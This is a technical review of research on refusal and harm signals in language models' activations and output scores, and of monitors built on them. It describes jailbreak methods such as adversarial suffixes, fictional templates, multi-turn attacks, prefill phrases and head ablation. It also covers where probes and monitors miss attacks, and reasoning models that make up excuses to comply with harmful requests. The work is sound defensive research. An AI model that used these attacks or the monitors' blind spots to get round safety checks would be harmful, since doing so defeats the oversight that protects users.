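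*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about later tokens and includes many more harmful answers. It tested three kinds of jailbreak on four chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. GCG appends an adversarial suffix, and DeepInception places the request inside a fictional template. The third attack is a four-turn conversation in which the attacker spends three turns making the topic seem normal, then makes the harmful request. Each combination of model and attack used 60 harmful prompts, for a total of 720 answers, of which Llama Guard 3 judged 285 harmful.

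For each model, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction halfway through the layers and projected the activations onto it as the model answered. The table gives the AUC of these projections for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones.

| Model | First token | First five tokens | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.797 |
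| Mistral-7B | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.728 |

Nearly all of the useful information was present at the first token in Llama, but most of it came later in Mistral and Qwen, so a monitor that read only the opening of their responses would have missed a lot. These results don't suggest that the signal simply starts strong and then fades.

Part of the improvement may come too late to be useful, though. By the end of an answer, the model has already written either the refusal or the harmful text, and its activations reflect that. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may also mix harm with refusal.

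### A lower reading can come from different wording

A refusal signal can also fall while the model is still refusing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied sparse features in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each of three layers, they picked the feature whose activity at the end of the prompt best distinguished upcoming refusals from other answers. They then counted how often these features were active over the first four tokens of the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts.

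The researchers first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Of the 100 answers, 91 opened with a refusal phrase. The share of positions where the layer-27 feature was active was 53.8 percentage points higher in these answers than in the other nine. For the layer-19 feature, the difference was 24.3 points.

On 40 prompts that were not used to choose the features, the gap for layer 27 was almost the same, at 54.1 points. The gap for layer 19 shrank to 11.5 points, with a 95% interval from −37.8 to 39.9. Only three of the 40 answers lacked a refusal opening, so even the layer 27 result depends on a small comparison group.

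The third feature, from layer 23, was active at some point in the first 16 tokens of only about 8% of the answers. It had been the best indicator of refusal at its layer while the model was processing the prompt. A monitor built on this feature would lose the refusal signal at the start of nearly every answer, including refusals.

Howard and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of positions where the layer-27 feature was active fell from 48.7% to 41.4%, and the share for the layer-19 feature fell from 32.7% to 28.9%. The shares for features that were about equally common but unrelated to refusal hardly changed.

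Part of this fall came from samples that no longer matched any known refusal opening, but part came from answers that still did. For the 91 prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the samples at a temperature of 2 divided as follows:

- In 57% of samples, the first four tokens were the same as in the greedy refusal. The layer-27 feature was active at 56.1% of positions.
- In 19%, the answer still opened with a known refusal phrase, but a different one. The feature was active at only 26.3% of positions.
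- The other 24% no longer matched a known refusal opening, although some of these may have been refusals in unfamiliar words.

So changing the phrasing was enough to halve the reading. This is a serious problem for any monitor that treats a drop as a warning, because the monitor could raise an alarm when a model is only refusing in an unusual way.

The layer may explain some of this. Howard and colleagues converted activations at intermediate layers into next-token predictions and found that "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28. The model settles on its wording in late layers, so a feature from layer 27 could easily follow the wording too. Yet before the model had written any of its answer, a linear classifier could predict from the last prompt token whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.992 on all seven models they tested.

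They used the regularity of refusal openings to design a decoding rule, which keeps models from losing refusals at high temperatures:

1. The model starts a greedy answer, and after each token a program checks whether the text could still be the beginning of a known refusal.
2. If it could not, the program throws the greedy text away and the model samples a normal answer at the chosen temperature.
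3. If the text remains compatible with a refusal to the end, the program returns the greedy answer.

At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the rule raised this to 98.3%. For prompts the models did not refuse, the rule increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%. A variant reads the activation at the last prompt token and skips the check when the classifier predicts with high confidence that the model will not refuse, which cuts the delay to at most 0.5%. Neither version adds protection when a jailbreak already changes the greedy answer.

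The text check works because models rarely start to comply and then refuse. Howard and colleagues found only 31 such answers among 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding. In these, the refusal typically began 22 tokens in, usually after an offer to help with something related. A low refusal reading at the first token of these answers would not have meant that a harmful answer was coming.

### Reading refusal from output scores

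Park and colleagues' main method does not use activations at all. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each step, the researchers compared the scores for words of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", with those for words of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal":

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

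Each $\mu$ is the average of the ten highest scores on its word list. A positive margin $S_t$ means that compliance words are ahead, and a negative one means that refusal words are. The crossing time is the first token at which refusal words take the lead:

$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{t \ge 1 : S_t < 0\}$$

If the margins at the first four tokens are 1.8, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4, the crossing time is 3, even though compliance words are ahead again at the fourth token. The crossing time records when a refusal signal first appears, not how long it lasts.

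Failed jailbreaks tended to cross earlier than successful ones, some of which never crossed. Over all 720 answers, the average margin for the first five tokens predicted success with an AUC of 0.771, and the crossing time did so with an AUC of 0.784. A monitor can therefore get some warning of a successful jailbreak within five tokens, without access to the model's activations.

Those figures overstate the method's reliability. The AUC for crossing time ranged from 0.519 for GCG on Qwen to 0.987 for GCG on Llama, where only five attacks had succeeded. Its average over the 12 combinations was 0.679, below the 0.702 of a simple search for refusal keywords. Pooling all the answers inflates the AUC because a score can do well just by separating easily jailbroken combinations from resistant ones, which wouldn't help a monitor on a single model.

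The margin averaged over a whole answer is a better measure of whether the refusal signal persists. By this measure, compliance words were ahead of refusal words in 92.3% of the successful attacks, but also in 49.7% of the failed ones, where Llama Guard 3 classified the answer as safe. So an answer can be safe even if the refusal signal doesn't persist.

The margin is also an imperfect substitute for reading activations. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and attack, it shifted toward refusal words as the projection onto the refusal direction rose, as expected. The relationship was strong in Llama but reversed for two of the three attacks on Qwen. Averaged over the four models, the margin for the whole answer had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.826 for the activation reading.

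Even this method needs more access than many services provide. Park and colleagues simulated an interface that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Only about 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were among them, and the resulting margins had almost no relation to the real ones.

### Stopping when no refusal appears

Park and colleagues used the crossing time to decide when to block an answer. If refusal words have not taken the lead by the fifth token, the program stops the answer and replaces it with a standard refusal. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the benefit varied greatly between attacks. The table gives the average over the four models.

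| Attack | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Multi-turn | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks on the four models. It lets an answer through if refusal words take the lead even once in the first five tokens, so this must have happened in all 41 answers before the models complied anyway.

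One remedy is to count a crossing only if refusal words stay ahead for several tokens in a row. When Park and colleagues required two tokens, the pooled AUC rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.791, but when they required three, it fell to 0.770. They did not report how either requirement would have changed the stopping rule's results, so it is unclear whether the stricter versions would have caught the multi-turn attacks.

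The false positives are a bigger problem. The rule stopped none of the plain harmless questions but 46.0% of harmless requests written in the format of one of the attacks. To reduce this, the researchers also required the margin before the first token to be below a threshold. False positives fell to 12.6%, but the rule lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. On Mistral, the extra condition barely helped, and the rule still stopped 44.4% of the harmless requests in attack format.

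The perfect result on plain questions is puzzling. Harmless answers should not favour refusal words, so one would expect them to go five tokens without a crossing and trigger the rule. The word lists may explain why this did not happen. The method splits phrases such as "I have to refuse" into separate tokens, so common words like "I" and "to" can count as signs of refusal, and the margin could drop below zero in ordinary prose. If so, the rule partly detects writing style, which would also help explain why the attack format caused so many false positives.

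### Persistence in diffusion models

Diffusion language models can settle a word in the middle of an answer before the first one, so researchers can separate how early a word is chosen from how near the beginning of the answer it appears. In ordinary models the two always coincide, because they choose words in order.

*Beyond Token Positions*, by Wang and colleagues, tested whether safety depends on when words are chosen or where they appear in the answer. The researchers inserted the phrase "Sure, here are the following steps:" into the blank answer before denoising began. This raised the attack success rate of LLaDA's chat version from 1.3% to 93.9% when the phrase was at the very start of the answer, and to 29.7% when it was three quarters of the way through. Words chosen early can therefore affect safety even when they appear late in the answer, although the beginning remains the most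 sensitive place.

In another experiment, the model had to fix "sorry" or "can't" in place at a chosen step if either word was already the top candidate at some position. For the base models, this reduced harmful answers when done in the first few steps but had little effect after about step 8.

These experiments give some context to the researchers' finding that refusal signals lasted longer in safe answers. The researchers counted the longest run of steps on which the total probability of refusal words stayed above a threshold. The threshold was only 0.59% for LLaDA and 0.22% for Dream, the other model. The count covered the first 16 positions of the answer.

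| Model and answer | Refusal word was top candidate at some point | Model fixed a refusal word | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.28 steps |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.86 steps |

Dream shows the same pattern as LLaDA. In unsafe answers, refusal words appear as candidates, but other words soon replace them, much as in the multi-turn attacks.

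The choice of tokens counted as a refusal signal may exaggerate how often unsafe answers contain one. Wang and colleagues selected tokens that safety training had made more probable on harmful prompts, and removed those that were also common on harmless programming tasks. LLaDA's ten highest-ranked tokens still included "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily occur in a helpful answer to a harmful request.

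The researchers then tried to preserve the signal with a decoding rule that applies to the first eight positions during the first eight steps. If refusal words at a position score above the threshold and also score higher than compliance words for three steps in a row, the rule fixes the most probable refusal word there. This reduced PAIR's success rate against LLaDA from 48% to 36%. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

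It is less clear that the three-step requirement contributed to this. Another attack, tested with 100 prompts, succeeded against LLaDA 8% of the time without the rule. When the rule required runs of one, two, three and four steps, the attack succeeded 7%, 8%, 6% and 5% of the time. These rates differ by at most three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

All of those readings come from output probabilities, but a monitor can also read a diffusion model's activations. The model computes an activation for every blank position before it fixes any word. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations in LLaDA to test whether they reveal a jailbreak that is hard to recognise from the prompt.

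In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) tracked activations throughout text generation in both types of model. At each step they measured how closely the model's internal state matched refusal, and they called the resulting series the Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics (SRI) signal. They found that refusal depends on how a model generates text as well as on what it has learned, so a pattern that is normal in one type of model may not be normal in the other.

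In harmful answers, Rahimi and colleagues observed what they call "incomplete internal recovery", in which the internal state moved partway back towards refusal but the text did not show it. If partial recoveries are common, a monitor should not treat every rise in the refusal signal as a sign that the danger has passed. A detector built on the SRI signal worked on attacks absent from its training data, and they report that it needed less than a hundredth of the extra computation of existing defences.

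## How the refusal signal changes in reasoning models

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its answer starts, so its refusal signal can drop at more points than a chat model's. Yin and colleagues found that the signal drops in the last few tokens before the answer, while Yang and colleagues, who tested some of the same models, found that it drops at the first token the model generates, at the start of its reasoning.

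### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict refusals, using 256 examples. The refusals were responses to AdvBench requests, and the rest were ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. For each example, they gave the model the request, its reasoning trace and the formatting tokens that close the trace, then recorded the last token's activation at the last layer. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

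They then ran the probe on every token of harmful requests and the traces that followed. Because traces differ in length, they rescaled the positions so that 0 was the first token of the prompt and 100 was the last token of the trace. The sharp drop in the probe's score, which they call the refusal cliff, came at the closing formatting tokens and was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose. The formatting tokens are the same in every trace, and harmless requests showed no cliff, so the tokens alone can't explain the drop.

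The high scores before the cliff are harder to interpret. The probe was trained only on the end of the trace and may work differently elsewhere. Its training data also mixed harm with refusal, so a high score in the middle of a trace that discusses a harmful request may partly reflect the harmful topic. The low score at the end is more reliable because it comes from the position the probe was trained on, and the probe gives it even though the request the model is about to answer is harmful.

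To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues looked at attention heads. Each layer's attention part contains several heads, and each head fetches its own information from earlier tokens and adds a separate vector to the residual stream. The researchers could therefore apply the probe's weights to one head's contribution at a time:

$$s_{i,h} = w \cdot \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

Here $\Delta h_{i,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ in layer $i$ adds at the cliff, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A low score means the head suppresses refusal. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative effects, and the researchers named them Refusal Suppression Heads.

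This score counts only what a head adds directly, although a head can also change what later layers add. Yin and colleagues therefore tested the heads by setting their outputs to zero. Removing 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, two of the unaltered models had rates of about 32% and 31% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but doing so can make the generated text incoherent. They also warn that such changes can damage unrelated abilities.

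They also used the cliff to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score in the trace, then trained on the 700 examples with the largest drops. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. The 700 examples are about 1.7% of the data, not the 1.3% given in the paper's introduction.

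The main comparison had no random set of 700 examples, so this result does not show that the size of the cliff identifies especially useful ones. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also got a low attack success rate by adding just 50 randomly chosen examples of safety reasoning to another model's training data.

### Onset refusal collapse

Yang and colleagues compared three reasoning models (R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B for short) with ordinary instruction-tuned chat models from the same families. The reasoning models were distilled, meaning they were trained on traces written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

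The researchers derived the refusal directions from the sibling models. They made pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and a tutorial on building a model. They used these pairs to identify 200 attention heads that contributed to refusal, then removed the heads and measured how the activations changed at each layer. They took the negative of the average change as the refusal direction for that layer. They then projected both models' activations onto these directions and averaged the results over the layers.

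On harmful prompts, the two models' readings were similar until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the sibling's reading stayed high while the reasoning model's dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse. If $S_t$ is the averaged reading, with $t = -1$ for the last prompt token and $t = 0$ for the first generated one, the gap between the models is

$$G_t = S_t^{\text{sibling}} - S_t^{\text{reasoning}}$$

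and the size of the collapse is

$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(|S_{-1}^{\text{sibling}}| + |S_{-1}^{\text{reasoning}}| + |S_0^{\text{sibling}}| + |S_0^{\text{reasoning}}|\right)}$$

If the sibling's reading rises from 4.0 to 4.4 and the reasoning model's falls from 3.6 to 0.8, the gap between them grows by 3.2, from 0.4 to 3.6. The four readings also average 3.2, so $R$ is 100%.

Each row of the table averages 100 harmful prompts.

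| Reasoning model | Sibling | Collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 189% | 180% to 200% |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 100% | 91% to 109% |

$R$ measures how much the gap between the reasoning model and its sibling widens, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning model's reading fell. If the reasoning model stayed at 3.6 while the sibling rose from 4.0 to 8.0, $R$ would still be 83%. The plotted readings do show the reasoning models dropping. The R1-7B comparison is also less closely matched than the other two, because that model's developers started from a maths version of Qwen2.5 rather than the general one.

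Different opening words may account for part of the collapse. The siblings often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry", whereas the reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even in traces that end in a refusal. Yang and colleagues converted activations at successive layers into next-token predictions and found that the late layers favoured these words whether or not the model later refused. Howard and colleagues found that a change of wording in a chat model can lower a refusal reading without changing the outcome. R1-8B had the largest collapse, but its reading also dropped on harmless requests, so the drop could cause false alarms.

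### Changing the first token

Yang and colleagues tested whether the start of the trace affects safety by forcing the models to begin it with a short phrase about safety. In a separate test, they added the refusal direction to the activations at only the first generated token. The table gives attack success rates on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests.

| Change at the start of the trace | R1-7B | R1-8B |
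|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One word prevented most of the harmful answers in R1-8B and more than half in R1-7B. A longer phrase was less effective in both models.

These results show that a small change at the start can alter the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the natural drop causes harmful answers. Adding a refusal direction makes models refuse more often anyway, and the experiment did not include the same change later in the trace, which would have shown whether the first token matters more than later ones.

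Yang and colleagues then developed SafeToken, an artificial token that they append to the end of the prompt. They trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. For R1-8B, this meant adjusting 4,096 numbers using 1,000 examples. SafeToken reduced attack success on StrongReject from 37.3% to 2.2% for R1-8B and from 49.2% to 4.8% for R1-7B. In R1-8B, it also prevented the drop at the first token and kept the refusal reading higher through the rest of the trace.

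SafeToken's position mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained a similar token for the start of the prompt, attack success rates were 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token.

However, SafeToken also increased excessive refusals on XSTest, from 5.2% to 11.6% for R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% for R1-7B. Attacks from WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, still succeeded against R1-8B 23.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks can stop a model from recognising harm, in which case preserving its refusal signal would not help much.

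### Why the two studies differ

Both studies examined R1-7B and R1-8B, so different models can't fully explain why they located the fall at opposite ends. They measured the signal in quite different ways:

| | Refusal cliff | Onset refusal collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Probe trained at the end of the reasoning model's traces | Directions from the sibling's attention heads |
| Layers | Last layer | Average over all layers |
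| Compared with | Earlier scores in the same trace | The sibling at the same token |
| Position | Rescaled from 0 to 100 | Counted in tokens from the start of generation |

The rescaling alone could hide a drop at the first generated token. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the trace has 450, that token is at position 10. If the trace has 950 tokens, it is at position 5. Averaging many traces would therefore spread the drop over a range of positions. The last token is always at 100, so a drop there stays sharp. Counting tokens from the start instead would line up the beginnings of the traces and blur a drop at the end.

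Both drops could occur in the same trace. The reading might fall when the model writes "Okay", recover as the trace discusses the harmful request, and fall again just before the answer. This would fit the gradual rise that Yin and colleagues saw before the cliff. Neither study ran both measurements on the same traces, which would test this.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a third pattern by measuring something else. They compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance, in four reasoning models. At each of 100 rescaled positions, they computed

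$$J(t) = \frac{\|\mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\|^2}{V(t)}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average last-layer activations of the two groups and $V$ is the total variance within them. A high value means that the groups are far apart relative to their spread. In all four models, $J$ was high at the first token of the trace, low in the middle and high again at the end, a shape that they call the refusal valley.

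The refusal signal can collapse at the first token and still separate the two groups well. If their refusal readings fall from 3 and 2 to 1 and 0, the gap between them is still 1. A monitor that adjusts for the normal level at each position could tell the groups apart, but one that uses the same threshold everywhere might not.

The valley could appear even if the model still represents its decision in the middle of the trace. Traces begin and end in similar ways, but halfway through, one might be at a comma and another in a list of laws. That variety increases $V$ and lowers $J$ even if the averages stay equally far apart.

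### How early the outcome is settled

Ri and colleagues also trained a probe on the first token's activation to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Most of this information was in the activation, since the token itself predicted very little. Probes on the prompt tokens performed poorly until the last few tokens, where performance rose sharply.

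To see how much the rest of the trace could change whether the model refused, the researchers cut traces short at several points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals, which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Disagreement averaged less than 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further after that.

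Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, present evidence that the trace plays a larger role in whether the model refuses. They collected 1,946 prompts, including many near the border between harmful and harmless. For each prompt they generated five traces, then five answers from each trace. In all four models they tested, answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers that shared only the prompt.

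They then looked for the point in a trace where the outcome is settled, using 32 prompts per model whose outcome varied from trace to trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. The first sentence often settled the outcome in R1-8B, while the outcome took shape more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

Small differences in the first sentence of the trace could strongly affect whether the model refused. For a request about identity theft, R1-8B almost always complied if the trace began with an attempt to work out how someone might commit the crime, but it refused all 15 times if the trace began with a statement that someone was asking how to do it. The same sentences had similar effects in R1-7B, perhaps because both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

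Both of those sentences began with "Okay, so". Later words can't affect a token's activations, so the activations at "Okay" are identical in both traces, and no monitor could tell them apart at that first token. This is consistent with the high AUC that Ri and colleagues found, because they tested their probe on many different prompts, most of which lead to the same outcome every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts whose outcome varies between runs.

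The difference between R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also limits how far the onset collapse can be generalised. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the collapse only in three distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function, and warn that findings from them may not transfer. R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, so training may not be the only explanation for the difference between them.

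A single direction may also capture less of the refusal in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing one direction made all four models comply more with harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than in chat models and did more damage to other abilities. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that the written reasoning also carries part of the refusal, so a weak reading at one formatting token doesn't rule out a refusal.

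### Falls in the middle of the trace

Some models generate reasons to comply with a harmful request partway through a trace, then comply. Yong and Bach studied this in s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Although nothing in that training was harmful, the model became much more likely to answer harmful requests. Its traces often included a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse for answering it, such as that the user might be a researcher.

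Yong and Bach computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, and took readings before and after each sentence. In 102 cases they had checked by hand, the harm reading fell by 2.9 on average across a sentence containing an excuse, and the compliance reading rose by 3.1. They also had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. With the new sentences, the readings changed by only 0.1 and −0.2.

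The model refused more often when the researchers strengthened the harm signal after a sentence that excused the request as educational, which suggests that the signal influences whether the model refuses. A drop in the harm reading alone would not show this, because the sentence's meaning could lower the reading whether or not the sentence affects the answer.

Even so, many switches between refusal and compliance within a trace happen after the answer is largely settled. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Whenever a trace switched sides, they sampled 100 answers from just before the switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95 of the 100 already agreed. An excuse in the trace also does not always lead to a harmful answer. After Yong and Bach added safety examples to the training data, about 37% of the model's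 safe responses still had an excuse in the trace.

Individual readings are also noisy. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. When the probes read one token at a time, their scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for probes that used the strongest values from the whole sequence. With training data from the model's own traces, the averages were about 0.86 and 0.96.

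The cliff and the collapse are both averages over many traces, so noise of this size doesn't refute them, but it makes either one harder to recognise in a single response.

The same study found that the harm reading fell clearly after the prompt in traces that led to safe answers, so a fall in a harm signal can be reassuring. The level where the reading settled by the end of the trace was among the most useful predictors.

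### Longer reasoning

More reasoning does not consistently strengthen or weaken refusal. When Yin and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and made the model answer immediately, the refusal signal dropped less sharply at the end of reasoning and the model refused more often. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that the refusal signal on harmful requests fell as unrelated reasoning grew longer, but changed little on harmless ones.

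Ri and colleagues, by contrast, found that making models think past their natural stopping point did not make them reconsider. When they compared answers with and without a reasoning trace, between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome. Where reasoning did change the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

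Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their predictions of harmful answers improved gradually as they used more of the trace. This could happen even if the outcome is settled early, because each additional token gives the monitor more noisy evidence about the same decision.

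## How token position and conversation history change a reading

A reading on a harm or refusal direction can be low even when the model still represents harm. The monitor may have read a token where the signal is hard to find, or the conversation may have changed what the direction measures. Good evidence shows that token position matters. The evidence on conversation history comes mainly from directions for factuality, so its implications for refusal are less certain.

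### Reading harm at an inserted header

The activations at the assistant header carry a clear harm signal just before an answer starts. Zhang and colleagues found that a monitor can get a similar signal in the middle of an answer by inserting the header again. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, has four steps:

1. The model writes its answer as usual, and a program pauses it at regular intervals, such as every 25 tokens.
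2. The program adds the header to a temporary copy of the text, as if the answer had ended and another were about to begin.
3. The model processes the header, and a linear probe reads the activation at one of its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is the word "assistant", read at layer 15.
4. If the probe detects harm, the program stops the answer. If not, it discards the copy and the model carries on from where it paused.

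The model reuses its stored computations for the earlier text, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is.

The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. On held-out examples, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate in models from several families, compared with about 67% for labelling everything harmless.

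The probes detected close to 100% of harmful prefills up to 2,500 tokens long, five times the length of the training answers. The models' own refusals faded at much shorter lengths. After a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.4% of AdvBench requests, but the probe detected all of them, so the model's activations still contained the information needed to recognise harm.

There is some doubt about what the probes learned. The prefills came from a GPT model that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. The paper's main text names two public collections, WildChat and WildJailbreak, as the source of the training conversations, but an appendix attributes the harmful ones to the same GPT model. If the appendix is right, a probe could have scored well by recognising that model's style.

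The jailbreak tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the target model wrote the answers in those tests. The probe, run every 25 tokens, reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words.

A second version of the method uses no probe. After inserting the header, the program lets the model write up to 20 tokens and stops the original answer if those tokens contain a refusal. This version detected 90.8% of the 500-token AdvBench prefills on Gemma-2-9B. It worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the probe still detected nearly everything. In that model, the probe could easily read harm at the header even when the header didn't lead to a refusal.

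### Why the last generated token gives a weaker reading

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the last token the model had generated before each pause. These were less accurate than the header probes at every layer in all the models they compared.

Their plots make the difference look larger. The plots show activations from Llama-3.1-8B at several depths, where harmful and harmless answers increasingly overlap at the last generated token but separate at the header. However, these activations have been reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The accuracy printed on each panel comes from a classifier trained on those two dimensions. Groups that overlap in such a plot may still be easy to separate in the original 4,096 dimensions, so the probes trained on full activations are better evidence.

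One likely reason for the difference is that much of the last generated token's activation reflects which word or punctuation mark it is, whereas the header is always the same. However, an inserted line break is also always the same, and it gave a weaker signal than the header tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the header is special because safety training teaches the model to decide there whether to refuse.

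They illustrate this with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs. In one harmful answer from Gemma 2, they followed seven features associated with refusal, one in each layer from 18 to 24. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text but became strongly active at the inserted header, particularly at the word "model" and the line break after it. The model then refused.

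This is a single example, and the transcoders came from the base version of Gemma 2 rather than the chat version being tested. It still shows that a low refusal reading can be misleading. The features were inactive while the model was writing harmful text, but a few formatting tokens activated them. The header reading describes a model that is about to start a new turn, so a high value does not mean that the model would have stopped the current answer by itself.

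### Averaging over ordinary tokens

Other studies do get useful readings from ordinary generated tokens. Park and colleagues averaged projections over whole answers, and in ForeSight, Wang and colleagues combined several layers at the first generated token. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that averages over tokens and combines layers. TrajGuard, another detector, follows activations as the model generates text. Zhang and colleagues' comparison probe used one layer and one token, so the lack of averaging might explain their worse results.

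The best test of this is in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), which trained probes at layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared several ways of combining tokens. Each probe scored finished responses and monitored responses as the model generated them.

| Reading | AUC on finished responses | Harmful responses detected during generation | Safe responses flagged during generation |
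|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Average over tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |

Once the response was complete, the reading at the last token worked nearly as well as an average over tokens. During generation, relying on the latest token missed far more harmful responses and also raised more false alarms, so a different threshold can't fully explain the gap. A finished response usually ends with a full stop or an end marker, but a monitor that reads every token must also handle the words before it. It also has many chances to make a mistake, because one unusually high reading is enough to flag a safe response.

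Averaging readings over several tokens could help distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Suppose readings average 2 in harmful text and 0 in harmless text, with a standard deviation of 2 from token to token. If the readings follow a bell curve, a random harmful token scores above a random harmless one about 76% of the time. Averaging 16 independent readings reduces the standard deviation to $2/\sqrt{16} = 0.5$, and the harmful average then exceeds the harmless one about 99.8% of the time. Readings from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

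Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this kind of averaging to train a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. If $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$ before conversion to a probability, the smoothed score is

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{z_t + z_{t-1} + \cdots + z_{t-M+1}}{M}$$

with $M = 16$. When the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces this one, because it needs only one stored number. Smoothing builds a requirement for persistence into the reading, since a single high score has little effect unless the scores around it are high too.

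The researchers also changed the training loss to put more weight on the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Their labels applied to whole conversations, so without this change, training would have pushed the probe to score the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmful. They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. Smoothing and the new loss each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further.

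Combining layers also helped. The best probe read every layer of the model and had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Probes that read fewer layers always did worse. Combining layers is not necessary, though, since Guan and colleagues got good results from a single layer.

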